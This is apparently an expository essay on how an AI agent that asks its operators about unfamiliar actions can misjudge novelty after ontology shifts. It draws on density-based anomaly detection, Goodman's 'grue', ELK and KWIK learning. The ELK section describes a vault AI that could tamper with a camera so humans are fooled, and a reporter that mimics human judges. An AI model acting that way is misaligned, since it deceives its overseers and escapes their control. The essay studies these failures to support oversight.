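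Suppose the agent describes each run by whether it uses a listed reaction and whether it uses the usual reactor. There are four possible descriptions, and any set of them defines a property. "Uses a listed reaction" covers two of the four, and so does "is new in exactly one respect". There are 2⁴ = 16 such properties, including the one that every run has and the one that no run has.

An approved run uses a listed reaction in the usual reactor. It shares a property with a run that uses a listed reaction in a new reactor if the property covers both runs' answer pairs. Such a property may or may not cover each of the other two pairs, so the runs share 2² = 4 properties. But by the same calculation, the approved run also shares four properties with a run that uses a new reaction in a new reactor.

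If there are *n* complete descriptions, any two things with different descriptions share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, and each has another 2ⁿ⁻² that the other lacks. They therefore always share one third of the properties that either has. Blumson also considers counting only the complete descriptions as properties, in which case two things with different descriptions share none. The agent can compare runs usefully only if it selects some properties or gives some more weight than others.

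### Choosing the basic terms

The agent could replace the two original questions with a different pair without losing any information. The original pair seems sensible because, under it, the run with only a new reactor is closer to the approved run than the run where everything is new is.

| Run | Listed reaction? | Usual reactor? | Are those two answers the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
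| New reactor only | Yes | No | No |
| New reaction and new reactor | No | No | Yes |

If the agent uses the first two questions, the second run shares one answer with the approved run and the third shares none. If it uses the last two questions, the second run shares none and the third shares one. The choice of questions therefore reverses which run counts as more familiar, even though the answers to either pair determine the answers to the other.

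Which question seems artificial depends on which two the agent starts with. The last question is defined here from the other two, but an agent that started with the last two could define the first from them. It would say that a run "uses a listed reaction" when the answers to the other two questions agree.

Goodman's best-known puzzle has the same symmetry. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but generalising from each word leads to different predictions about emeralds examined afterwards. Rejecting "grue" because its definition mentions a date depends on taking "green" and "blue" as basic words. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" swaps the two colours, would need to mention the date to define "green" as "grue if examined before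 the date, and bleen otherwise". Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treated the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as two cases of one kind of relativity that comes from logic and language, and proved a general theorem to cover both.

A laboratory version of "grue" would be "uses a listed reaction before the new reactor arrives, or a new process afterwards". Every run approved so far fits this description. An agent with this as a basic concept would regard the first new process after the reactor arrives as familiar. A learned model could have such a concept even though no designer would choose it, because designers don't choose a learned model's concepts one by one.

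An agent cannot use similarity to choose its description of the world without reasoning in a circle, because it needs a description before it can measure similarity. In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) says that the intuitive reason for expecting the next emerald to be green is that two green emeralds are more similar than two grue emeralds would be if only one of the two were green. But he adds that a general notion of similarity has dubious scientific standing.

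### Three ways to measure a vessel

Many systems for detecting novelty use probability density instead of a count of shared properties. They learn how densely the training examples fill each part of a space of possible cases, and flag a new case if it falls where examples are sparse. Density is probability per unit of some scale, so changing the scale changes the density.

Suppose the approved runs differ only in the size of the vessel, and all vessels have the same shape. Let *x* be a vessel's width as a fraction of the largest width, so *x* lies between 0 and 1. The approved runs have density 2*x*, so the agent has seen wide vessels more often than narrow ones. It asks its operators when the density is below 0.5, which means it asks about any vessel with *x* below 0.25. One sixteenth of the approved runs used vessels that narrow.

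The agent could also describe a vessel by its cross-section, which is proportional to *x*², or by its volume, which is proportional to *x*³. Converting a density to a new scale means dividing it by the rate at which the new measure changes with the old one. The density 2*x* therefore becomes 2*x* ÷ 2*x* = 1 for the cross-section and 2*x* ÷ 3*x*² = 2/(3*x*) for the volume.

| Description | Density of approved runs | When the agent asks, with a threshold of 0.5 | Most novel vessel |
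|---|---|---|---|
| Width, *x* | 2*x* | When *x* is below 0.25 | The narrowest |
| Cross-section, *x*² | 1 everywhere | Never | None |
| Volume, *x*³ | 2/(3*x*) | Never | The largest, *x* = 1 |

When the agent uses volume, the order reverses, but with the old threshold of 0.5 it never asks, because the density never falls below 2/3. Designers might reset the threshold so that the agent again asks about the least dense sixteenth of approved runs. It would then ask about vessels wider than about 0.97 and use the smallest ones without asking. Even if the agent keeps using width but measures it in units half the size, every density halves, and with the threshold still at 0.5 it asks about a quarter of the approved runs instead of a sixteenth.

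None of these descriptions is strange. A chemist might prefer volume, because a large batch produces more heat and is harder to cool. But that reason depends on knowledge of what can go wrong, which the approved runs don't contain.

### A perfect model has the same problem

Researchers had already noticed that density could be a poor guide to novelty. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, failed to recognise pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. Many researchers blamed inaccurate density estimates, but *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) showed that the problem remains even when the estimates are exact.

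Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently powerful model, a continuous and reversible change of description should not affect what counts as an anomaly, because it neither adds nor removes information. Density-based methods violate this principle, and Le Lan and Dinh show how badly they can violate it. Their result assumes that the density is positive at every possible point and that the set of possible points is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members.

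Under these assumptions, some reversible redescription makes the density the same everywhere. In one dimension, it replaces each point with the fraction of the distribution below it. For the vessels that fraction is *x*², which is why using the cross-section made them all look equally familiar. The typicality test, an alternative method that flags unusually high density as well as low density, also fails here because every point has the usual density.

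Le Lan and Dinh then prove that a redescription can produce almost any ranking. For any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, stretching or squeezing the space along a single dimension can make the density at every point equal to that score. A region of ordinary cases can therefore become the least dense part of the space.

Requiring the agent's internal description to follow a fixed distribution, such as a bell curve, isn't enough to prevent this in two or more dimensions. For any two points inside the region, there is a redescription that swaps their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The proof rotates a small area containing both points by a half-turn, with the rotation decreasing to zero at the area's edge. If the laboratory agent's designers checked only the overall distribution after an update, they could miss that an accepted synthesis and a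 forbidden one had changed places.

The choice of description can cause trouble even when nobody deliberately changes it. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all in shades of black. About one in a thousand was white, and about one in ten thousand was a particular dark grey. Most people would pick out the white pixels as odd, but a perfect density model flags only the dark grey ones. The white pixels all lie in a very small region of the space of colours, so their probability density is about as high as that of the black ones.

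These theorems show that a harmful redescription exists, but not that an agent would arrive at one by learning. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely tamper with inputs to defeat a detector, though cameras and image processing apply transformations that nobody chose with novelty detection in mind. But many ontology shifts change more than a reversible redescription does, because the old and new descriptions don't carry the same information. Learning about isotopes, for example, adds distinctions, and regrouping procedures by yield removes them.

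### Saying what the unfamiliar looks like

Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the missing assumption explicit. One way is to divide the density of familiar cases by the density of a second, background distribution, which represents the cases the agent should flag. A reversible redescription changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022; OOD means "out of distribution") argues that this ratio is a principled method, not a mere fix for the failures of density.

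In the vessel example, the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar density is the same whether the agent measures vessels by width or by volume, but it depends on which background distribution of unfamiliar runs someone chooses. If unfamiliar runs are spread evenly over volumes, their density by width is 3*x*², and the ratio is 2*x* ÷ 3*x*² = 2/(3*x*). Measuring by volume gives the same ratio, so the agent now finds the largest vessel most novel in both descriptions. If unfamiliar runs are instead spread evenly over widths, the ratio is 2*x*, and the narrowest vessels are most novel.

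Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) defend density on similar grounds in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They agree that it is "inherently space-dependent", but prove that it gives the best possible ranking in a space where the unfamiliar cases are uniformly spread. They suspect that a suitable space always exists, but leave the question to later work.

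They also tested whether a better description helps in practice, using the internal features of a trained image classifier instead of pixels. A model learned the density of CIFAR-10 images in this feature space, then had to recognise images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories, as unfamiliar. The chance that it ranked a random CIFAR-10 image as more familiar than a random CIFAR-100 image was 0.869, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With the two collections swapped, the score was 0.731. A better description can therefore help, at least where the classifier's training suits the task. Here, the classifier had been trained to tell kinds of objects apart, and the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of objects. Features learned for predicting yields might work much less well for the laboratory agent's boundary.

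Researchers still disagree about what caused the original failures. Some assume that familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap, and conclude that inaccurate models are to blame. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight noise in the images would make the two distributions overlap. Overlap is easy to imagine in the laboratory, since two runs may look identical in the instrument records when the operators authorised only one of them. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, warns that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good detection. However, such failures may be less common outside images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tries to explain why they are rare in tabular data, and a laboratory's records are more like tables than photographs.

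Using a background distribution brings back part of the burrito problem, because designers who could not list every poison now have to specify how unfamiliar actions are distributed. A background written in terms of reagents and glassware does not cover engineered bacteria. If the agent instead adopts a new uniform background each time its description of the world changes, the ratio loses the stability that made it attractive.

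### Familiar parts and unfamiliar wholes

A more detailed description of the world can make an agent stop asking for approval, even though it lets the agent notice more differences between actions. Suppose the laboratory agent first knows 40 approved syntheses only by name. A forty-first is new, so the agent asks. Later it learns to see each synthesis as a sequence of five steps chosen from 12 known ones, such as heating, stirring and filtering, with repeats allowed. There are 12⁵ = 248,832 such sequences. Operators have approved only about one in 6,200 of them, but all of them consist of familiar steps, so an agent that judges familiarity by steps alone would not ask about any of them.

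The order of steps can matter greatly. Heating a vessel and sealing it may each be routine, but heating it after sealing it may burst it. The agent could therefore compare longer sequences of steps in a synthesis.

| What the agent compares | Number possible | Number that 40 approved sequences can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 12 | All 12 |
| Two steps in a row | 144 | All 144 |
| Three steps in a row | 1,728 | At most 120 |
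| Whole five-step sequences | 248,832 | 40 |

Comparing pairs may not help at all, because 36 well-chosen sequences can include every possible pair, and all 248,832 sequences then consist of familiar pairs. With triples, at least 1,608 of the 1,728 are new, so the agent would have many more occasions to ask. The 40 examples do not show which of these comparisons the operators had in mind when they gave their approval.

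If the agent describes each run molecule by molecule and compares whole runs, no run matches an earlier one, so it asks about all of them. If it instead compares one molecular collision at a time, it may find that it has seen every type of collision before and never ask. Finer detail makes whole runs less familiar but their parts more familiar, so an agent can ask too often or too rarely even when its model is completely accurate.

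Capability gains make the second mistake more likely, because understanding a problem is largely a matter of breaking it into known parts. A chemist who has mastered the 12 steps will rightly see many new syntheses as routine. An agent that learns chemistry well will see them the same way, unless its boundary requires it to compare larger pieces.

### Does nature supply the right description?

A natural reply is that some predicates, such as "green" and "acid", pick out real divisions in the world, while others, such as "grue", do not. A predicate is projectible if people can safely extend it from observed cases to new ones, and Quine describes such a predicate as one that is true of all and only the things of a kind. Chemistry suits this reply because its elements and types of reaction support a vast number of successful predictions. If capable agents all converge on such divisions, a boundary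 drawn along them might survive most changes.

The reply has to show that nature determines which divisions count and how much, as well as that real divisions exist. The width, cross-section and volume of a vessel are all real, but they gave three different boundaries. Similarly, carbon and carbon-14 are both real kinds, so being real isn't enough to decide which one the agent should use.

Blumson examines two attempts to identify a privileged set of properties. David Lewis suggested that physics supplies a short list, such as the charges and masses of particles. But ordinary objects don't usually resemble each other in those respects, so the list helps little in comparing two syntheses. David Armstrong allowed combined properties such as "red and square", if something has them, but excluded either-or properties such as "red or square".

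Armstrong's proposal is too strict. Suppose an object is red and square, and both are genuine properties. "Red and square" is then a genuine property too. But being red is logically equivalent to being "red, or red and square", and Armstrong excludes such alternatives between two properties unless the two are the same. So "red" must be the same property as "red and square", and by the same reasoning so must "square". Under his proposal, each object therefore has at most one genuine property, and no two different objects share any.

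Blumson proposes keeping all the properties and weighting them by how natural or important they are. This avoids the absurd result that all things are equally similar to one another, but it leaves open whether the weights reflect the world or someone's interests. Goodman thought importance changes with every shift of context. Some proofs about agents that ask for help assume a suitable measure of distance between situations.

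The natural weights would also have to agree with what the operators care about. The operators may want the agent to ask about a bottle of reagent because nobody signed for it, even though its molecules are identical to those in the stockroom bottle. An agent that described the laboratory perfectly in chemical terms would have no reason to treat the two bottles differently. Permission, ownership and responsibility are real social facts, but to represent them the agent would need to describe people as well as molecules. It would also need to know that these facts matter to its boundary. Theorems on when different ontologies must share concepts may help to show that a concept survives an update, but the operators' concept has to be among those that survive.

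Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, discusses a popular way to tell "green" from "grue" in a version of the puzzle where an emerald's being grue depends on whether anyone has observed it. An observed green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it would not have been grue. The laboratory agent could similarly ask of each approved run whether the operators would still have accepted it if the vessel had been larger, or if nobody had signed for the materials. If not, the changed feature belongs in the boundary, whether or not it marks a division in nature. The agent cannot learn the answer from the approved examples, because every one of them had the signature. It has to ask the operators, or predict the answer with the same world model whose changes put the boundary in doubt.

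## Whether a boundary can be extended safely one step at a time

The laboratory agent could ask its operators less often by extending its boundary in small steps. It would admit a new synthesis only when it was certain that the synthesis belonged, add it to the approved examples, and judge the next one against the larger collection. AI safety researchers Alex Flint, Adam Shimi and Robert Miles analysed such a procedure without recommending it. They argued that a certain type of solution to another problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), would make the procedure possible. The procedure would then work so well, they argued, that such a solution probably cannot exist.

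### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked how people could get a trained model to report what it knows when its concepts may differ from theirs. Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery. Its AI predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to human judges. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, yet produce a video that looks just as good. But the predictor must take the tampering into account to get the video right, so it contains the information people need.

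Designers could add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would score perfectly on those cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the video would give. The two disagree only where people would be fooled. If the people labeling the training cases make a mistake, the simulator scores better than the translator because it repeats the mistake.

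A capability gain can make the wrong reporter more likely. Designers might penalise complicated reporters, hoping that translation needs a shorter program than simulating human reasoning. Christiano, Cotra and Xu found that this helps only while the predictor's model is fairly small. The simulator's length depends on the human's world model, which stays the same, but the translator may have to grow with the predictor's model. In the worst case, the model that predicts best has no component that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". They thought radical new physics was an unlikely cause of such a mismatch, and worried more about models whose internal workings are too messy for people to recognise as abstractions of any kind.

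Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a deliberately narrow problem. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* described the goal as getting a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. ARC had not reached that goal at the time. For every training method it had thought of, it could describe a case in which the model would give a plainly bad answer despite knowing better. ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, kept the example of a diamond in a vault and asked how to tell a prediction that the diamond will really stay there from a prediction that someone will make it appear to stay.

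Similarly, the laboratory agent has to judge whether a synthesis is one that the operators accept. The concept of an accepted synthesis is the operators', but the agent must apply it using its own model of chemistry.

### What a safe extension would have to do

Flint, Shimi and Miles responded to ARC's request for feedback by defining what an automatic solution would have to achieve. They start with a question that has a true yes-or-no answer in every case under consideration. The **easy set** contains cases that people can answer perfectly and can recognise as easy. For the vault, it might contain the plans that use only one piece of machinery. In another of their examples, the predictor translates Hungarian into English, and the question is whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology. The easy set then contains essays with a child's vocabulary.

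They define a boundary as the set of cases that receive the answer YES. It is **conservative** if every YES is correct, even if some NO answers are wrong. It is **helpful** if it includes at least one case outside the easy set. A boundary that is both must therefore correctly include at least one such case.

Yudkowsky calls a concept conservative if it stays close to its examples, but a conservative boundary here may extend far beyond its examples as long as it is always right. A synthesis with carbon-14 may fit the laboratory agent's conservative concept, but if the operators would reject it, a boundary that admits it is not conservative in the sense used here.

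Each requirement is easy to meet without the other. A reporter that never answers YES is conservative, and so is one that memorises the easy cases and rejects everything else. A reporter that answers at random will probably be helpful by accident. Flint, Shimi and Miles define a method that takes a finite set of correctly labelled easy cases and must always find a boundary that is both conservative and helpful. To keep the task fair, they let the method assume that some simple function of the predictor's internal activity, such as the average of two particular neurons, gives a suitable boundary. They don't define "simple", and a strict definition may make such a predictor hard to find, while a loose one may make it hard to find the function.

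### From one new case to all of them

Suppose the operators can judge every synthesis that runs in ordinary glassware below 100 °C. These are the first easy set, *E*₀, and the ones the operators accept form the first boundary, *B*₀. The method then finds a boundary *B*₁ that is conservative and helpful, so it returns YES for at least one synthesis outside *E*₀, perhaps one at 105 °C. Because *B*₁ is conservative, that answer is correct.

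The agent can now combine the two boundaries:

*B*′ = *B*₀ ∪ *B*₁

The union outputs YES whenever either boundary does. Neither boundary ever outputs YES incorrectly, so the union doesn't either. The agent now has correct answers for the newly admitted syntheses, so it adds them to the easy set to get a larger set *E*₁. It then trains a new predictor, perhaps with different sensors or on a different prediction task, and applies the method again.

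Flint, Shimi and Miles then ask where this could end. A fixed point is a boundary that another round would leave unchanged. Their hypothesis is that designers can always find a suitable predictor for the next, larger easy set until it contains every case. Each round then adds something, so the process cannot rest at any boundary that still leaves out a true YES. The only fixed point is a boundary that answers every case correctly. (Their statement needs a small repair. Once the easy set contains every true YES, no conservative boundary can be helpful, even if some true NOs remain outside the set. The hypothesis should make an exception for that point too. The final boundary is still right everywhere, because it says NO to everything that remains.)

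They did not prove that the process would reach the fixed point, and they found no formal contradiction in supposing that it does. They had set out to prove that such a method is impossible, and acknowledged that they had not done so. They concluded informally that a method with a safety guarantee would either not generalise at all, which would make it useless, or generalise a great deal, which they did not find credible. Even a proof of impossibility would rule out only a mechanical extension, with a guarantee, from a finite set of easy cases to cases that people do not yet understand. It would not affect ordinary statistical learning, and people could still study a model piece by piece to work out which parts correspond to their concepts.

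### A mirror-imaged dog and a mirror-imaged diamond

They found unlimited generalisation implausible because they think people use their values to extend a concept. ELK was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid values. Miles explained in *Robert Miles's Shortform* that the system was meant to learn human concepts so that people could understand a proposed plan and judge it for themselves. The training questions would be factual, such as whether the diamond is on its pedestal. Miles argued that such questions cannot show how people would extend their concepts to very different situations.

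One of the three had seen a small example at a paragliding event that separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could have adjusted the categories in several reasonable ways, and they chose one based on the purpose they wanted the categories to serve. A system trained only on who held a licence would have had no information about that purpose.

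Flint, Shimi and Miles argued that a system trying to avoid the problem by extending a concept a little way and then stopping would need to understand people's values to know when to stop. In the discussion of their argument, they gave the example of a robot surgeon whose plan would turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would all work, but it could not digest any food on Earth and would starve. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness might order an autopsy and learn that everything looked normal. If the same thing happened to the diamond in the vault, the diamond would still be there and nobody would mind.

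Moving or rotating the dog is harmless, and mirror-imaging it is also a simple geometric operation, so the system cannot tell from the geometry alone where to stop. Designers could forbid all mirror-imaging without much inconvenience to the diamond's owner, but they would first have to think of it, and then of the next operation like it. They could instead forbid all sophisticated plans, but their system would then lose out to less cautious ones.

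Chemists face the same problem in ordinary work. The two mirror-image forms of a drug molecule have the same atoms and bonds and melt at the same temperature, yet one may cure a patient while the other does nothing or causes harm. A laboratory AI that had learned to ignore which way a flask is turned might also ignore which form is inside it.

The example is convincing against any rule based on shape alone, but it is weaker evidence that the agent must understand human values in general. To reject the plan for the dog, a system needs two facts, that dogs must digest food and that owners want them to live, and these cover a small part of what people value. One commenter also thought that examples could teach a system some caution. If every licensed pilot in the examples is experienced and no unlicensed pilot is, the system can detect a pilot who has only one of the two features and decline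 to answer. But the commenter saw that the system would still have to prefer some features over others, since the unlicensed pilots might also all be named John, Sarah or Kelly. The reply was that detecting unfamiliar cases is the right aim, but that "unfamiliar" has to mean unfamiliar in ways that matter to people.

### Where the information would come from

Several readers objected that repetition cannot create information. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that operators would accept a new synthesis. If it records the synthesis as 99 per cent likely, it learns nothing beyond what its original examples already implied. It could record the synthesis as certain, but then it would be adding 1 percentage point of confidence without evidence. A learner that has already drawn every valid conclusion from its evidence cannot expect to improve by studying its own predictions.

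Flint, Shimi and Miles shared the intuition that repetition should not work, and had described the procedure to cast doubt on any method that would permit it. But they did not think the objection was decisive, because nobody knows how much can be inferred from the original examples. A real learner doesn't draw every valid conclusion at once, so the rounds might be steps in one long calculation, just as the lines of a proof help a mathematician reach a theorem without adding information to the axioms. The objector answered that if the easy cases contained enough information, an ordinary classifier might find the right boundary without any rounds.

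The easy cases often don't give the laboratory agent enough information. Repetition may help it work out difficult chemistry, but not a preference its operators have never expressed, such as whether a technician's signature matters.

The hypothesis about predictors is open to a similar doubt. A commenter argued that it produces the surprising result by itself, because it assumes either that information appears from nowhere or that the easy set already contains everything. An ELK method could be very useful without satisfying the hypothesis. Flint, Shimi and Miles thought it would be surprising if designers ever ran out of prediction tasks that could teach a model enough to settle one more case. But a new prediction task can teach a model more about the world without teaching it what people would accept.

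### Steps that never lead anywhere

A boundary can also grow forever without covering much. In a counterexample based on the Hungarian essays, the first easy set contains simple essays of fewer than 100,000 characters. Each round admits essays one character longer, provided that the extra characters are trailing spaces. Every round is helpful and no answer is wrong, but the process only learns to ignore trailing spaces. Its limit is the original test applied after those spaces are removed. A good method could still improve on that limit, so it is not a fixed point, but the process never gets beyond it.

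The laboratory agent could do the same by admitting versions of already accepted syntheses with one extra rinse, then two, and so on. It could report thousands of successful extensions without learning anything about new reactors.

Flint, Shimi and Miles accepted the point and suggested a stronger guarantee, that each round would settle a fixed percentage of the remaining cases. At 10 per cent a round, fewer than a tenth of the cases would remain after 22 rounds. This guarantee strengthens the argument, but it is much harder to believe that a method can settle a tenth of all remaining cases each round than that it can settle a single case.

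Without it, even a process that misses nothing may take too long. A commenter imagined 500 switches, each on or off, with half of the 2⁵⁰⁰ settings safe. At one setting per round, the agent would need about 10¹⁵⁰ rounds. The commenter estimated that the universe could have performed only about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. The reply was that even a procedure that works only in principle would be strange enough to count against the method. That is a fair defence of a theoretical argument, but it gives no reason to expect a real agent to extend its boundary to everything.

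### Growth that stops by itself

Another commenter expected the process to stop at a safe place, because an agent could admit exactly those cases that follow from the examples under weak assumptions, as logical consequences do. In a related objection, people in two possible worlds give the same answers to every easy case but different answers to some new one. An agent that must never wrongly say YES has to say NO to the new case, because it cannot tell which world it is in.

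Flint, Shimi and Miles replied that this reasoning would also rule out statistical learning. Labelled pictures of cats and dogs always fit some other distinction too, yet classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs. The reply isn't convincing, because a classifier is allowed to make mistakes, while a conservative boundary, as they define it, must never give a false YES.

Yudkowsky's number example shows how a boundary can stop growing. Suppose an agent considers only three of the rules that fit 3, 5, 13 and 19: all odd numbers, odd numbers from 3 to 19, and primes from 3 to 19. It says YES only when all three agree, so it accepts 7, 11 and 17, which were not among its examples. Adding them to the examples changes nothing, because all three rules already included them. The agent has generalised a little and then stopped without separate knowledge of when to stop, so it doesn't have to choose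 between not generalising at all and generalising a great deal.

But its safety depends on the list of rules. If the person had only the four original numbers in mind, admitting 7 was a mistake. Adding the rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" to the list would prevent that mistake, but the agent would then admit nothing new. The set of rules a learner can consider is called its hypothesis class. If the class contains every possible rule, the agent never admits a new case, because for any new case, some two rules fit all the examples but disagree about it. With a smaller class the agent can admit new cases, but they are guaranteed to be correct only if the class contains the true rule.

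So when an agent generalises safely, part of the information comes from whoever limited its hypothesis class. If every rule it considers for "healthy" ignores handedness, they will all classify the mirror-imaged dog as healthy.

An ontology shift can restart the growth. If the agent loses the concept of a prime and drops that rule, it also admits 9 and 15 without being given any new answers. A new concept can have the opposite effect if it gives the agent another rule that fits the examples but excludes some cases the agent was ready to accept.

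### Leaving doubtful cases unanswered

One reader asked why a reporter could not answer the easy questions and a few of the hard ones, then stop. Flint, Shimi and Miles replied that anyone who rejects their conclusion must reject one of three assumptions: that the question has a true answer, that the method always gets at least one new case right, or that it never wrongly says YES. Giving up any of these entirely would make the method useless. The reader answered that a true answer need not exist in every case. A reporter could recognise the easy cases, solve some hard but unambiguous ones, and call the rest ambiguous. An AI looking for a plan that keeps the diamond safe could then choose one that clearly does, without deciding whether a diamond is still the same one after someone takes it apart and reassembles it.

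This answer is persuasive, and the second assumption can be weakened in the same way. A method that finds new cases for only the first few easy sets would be useful, but it would not lead to a boundary that covers every case.

Another commenter noticed that the set of cases seemed to change during the argument. At first it contains only cases with clear answers, and Flint, Shimi and Miles allow designers to exclude a diamond that has been ground to dust. But when they argue that generalisation requires values, they rely on cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. The hypothesis that a suitable predictor always exists is a stronger claim when the set is larger. If the set includes cases without a clear answer, there is already good reason to reject the hypothesis, so it isn't surprising that assuming it leads to strange results.

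Christiano and colleagues had limited ELK to clear cases from the start, and thought this might be enough for safety. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and an AI can avoid such outcomes without classifying them. They also suggested asking why something looks the way it does. An AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields should still say that a chair is the one someone sat on a minute ago. If somebody has secretly swapped the chair for a copy, it looks the same for a different reason, and the AI should not say it is the same one. The laboratory agent could similarly ask whether a reagent bottle looks normal because it has stood untouched in the stockroom or because someone refilled it.

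The laboratory agent can ask its operators about an ambiguous case, which a yes-or-no reporter can't do. But it must first notice the ambiguity. The mirror-imaged dog looks clearly healthy to anyone who doesn't know about handedness, and an agent that does know may still not realise that it matters.

### When the agent becomes its own precedent

The union of two boundaries is safe only if neither ever wrongly returns YES. No real system meets that standard, and the union keeps every wrong YES from either boundary. If each extension independently has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that 100 extensions are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

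| Number of extensions | Chance of no error at 99% each | Chance of no error at 99.99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% |

A commenter worked out a larger example with 20 switches, which have 1,048,576 possible settings, half of them safe. A predictor that errs once in 1,024 cases would make around 512 mistakes by the time it had admitted about half a million settings one by one. Flint, Shimi and Miles agreed that requiring perfect accuracy was unreasonable and that they would probably have to weaken the requirement.

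They suggested training several reporters and admitting a case only if all of them output YES. If two reporters are each wrong 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only about one case in 10,000. But reporters trained on the same examples may make the same mistakes. The suggested remedy was to give each one different sensors, such as cameras, laser rangefinders and microphones. A commenter objected that no two sets of sensor data are completely different, because the same physics produces both. In a laboratory, for example, a balance, a thermometer and a camera would all fail to distinguish a drug molecule from its mirror image.

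The errors in a chain of extensions are unlikely to be independent either. If mistakes tend to occur together, the chance of making none can be higher than 37 per cent, but one mistake may be accompanied by many others. Suppose the operators have approved a reaction at 80 °C, and the agent treats anything within 5 °C of an accepted run as familiar. If its own runs count as accepted, 20 extensions of 5 °C each can take it to 180 °C. If only the operators' approvals count, it must ask before going above 85 °C.

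The agent's own precedents can also stop it from correcting itself. Suppose the agent in the number example has admitted 7 and recorded it as a known member of the category. If it later learns to consider the correct rule, "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", it will reject that rule for excluding 7, even though its only evidence for 7 was its own guess. An old mistake might therefore remain after the agent's world model improves.

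Christiano and colleagues faced a related risk in a plan for deciding what a powerful AI should do. A person would choose somebody to decide on their behalf, usually a version of themselves from the near future, who would choose the next person, and so on. Small errors at each step could lead the process astray. They considered the risk reasonable and essentially unavoidable, because people already take it when they make everyday choices that change who they become. This is less reassuring for the laboratory agent, because every choice in their plan is supposed to reflect a person's judgement, even when the AI has to predict it. An agent that follows its own precedents may extend its boundary a hundred times without considering anyone else's judgement.

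One reader proposed that the agent should become less confident the further it extrapolates, and thought that the paradox arose only from treating guesses as equal to the original examples. The laboratory agent could do this by recording where each precedent came from. It would treat its own successful runs as evidence about chemistry, but only the operators' answers as evidence about what they accept. When its confidence fell too low, it would ask the operators, and their answer would add information that repeated runs could not. If the operators objected to a run at 100 °C, the agent could also use its records to find and withdraw every extension that depended on that run.

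## Why agents that learn from a mentor ask less and less

An agent that treats only its operators' answers as evidence of what they accept should need fewer answers as it collects more of them. This decline is a goal in the main formal models of such agents, where the agent can consult a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent succeeds if it stays safe while referring a shrinking share of its decisions to the mentor. The proofs that an agent can do this depend on assumptions about what it can represent, and an ontology shift can break those assumptions without making the agent ask more often.

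### Four rules about solvent

*Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, introduced the KWIK framework, named after the title's initials. A KWIK learner must either predict accurately or output "I don't know". *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the aim as learning a concept exactly with the fewest abstentions. In effect, one wrong answer is worse than any finite number of questions.

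When there are only a few possible rules, the learner can keep every rule that fits the mentor's answers so far, as in Yudkowsky's number example. Suppose the laboratory agent orders solvent and considers four rules, which set the limit for an ordinary order at 10, 20, 30 and 40 litres. It places an order if every remaining rule allows it, drops the order if every remaining rule forbids it, and asks the mentor otherwise.

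| Order | Limits still possible, in litres | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 litres | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Places the order |
| 15 litres | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Asks, hears "yes" and rules out 10 |
| 25 litres | 20, 30, 40 | Asks, hears "no" and rules out 30 and 40 |
| 18 litres | 20 | Places the order |
| 12 litres, for a new process | 20 | Places the order |

After two questions, only one rule remains, so the agent never asks again. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so an agent that starts with *N* possible rules can ask at most *N* − 1 questions.

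The last order is a mistake if the operators' rule also depends on what the solvent is for. Their "yes" to 15 litres concerned an accepted synthesis, but none of the agent's four candidate rules depends on purpose, so the agent applied the answer to the new process as well. Its predictions are sure to be correct only if its hypothesis class contains the true rule, an assumption known as realizability. The limit of *N* − 1 questions holds without this assumption, so an agent whose hypothesis class lacks the true rule stops asking within the same limit.

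The agent also can't discover the problem by asking questions. It asks only when some of the remaining rules allow an order and others forbid it, so at least one rule will fit any answer it gets. To learn that all four rules are wrong, it would need information it didn't ask for, such as a complaint about the 12-litre order.

*Online Learning with Abstention* drops the realizability assumption and proves bounds on regret, which measures how far a learner falls short of the best option in its class. Low regret is a sensible goal when the class contains a good approximation to the truth. But the laboratory agent's best option is still a limit on volume, and every limit that allows the 15-litre order also allows the 12-litre order for a new process.

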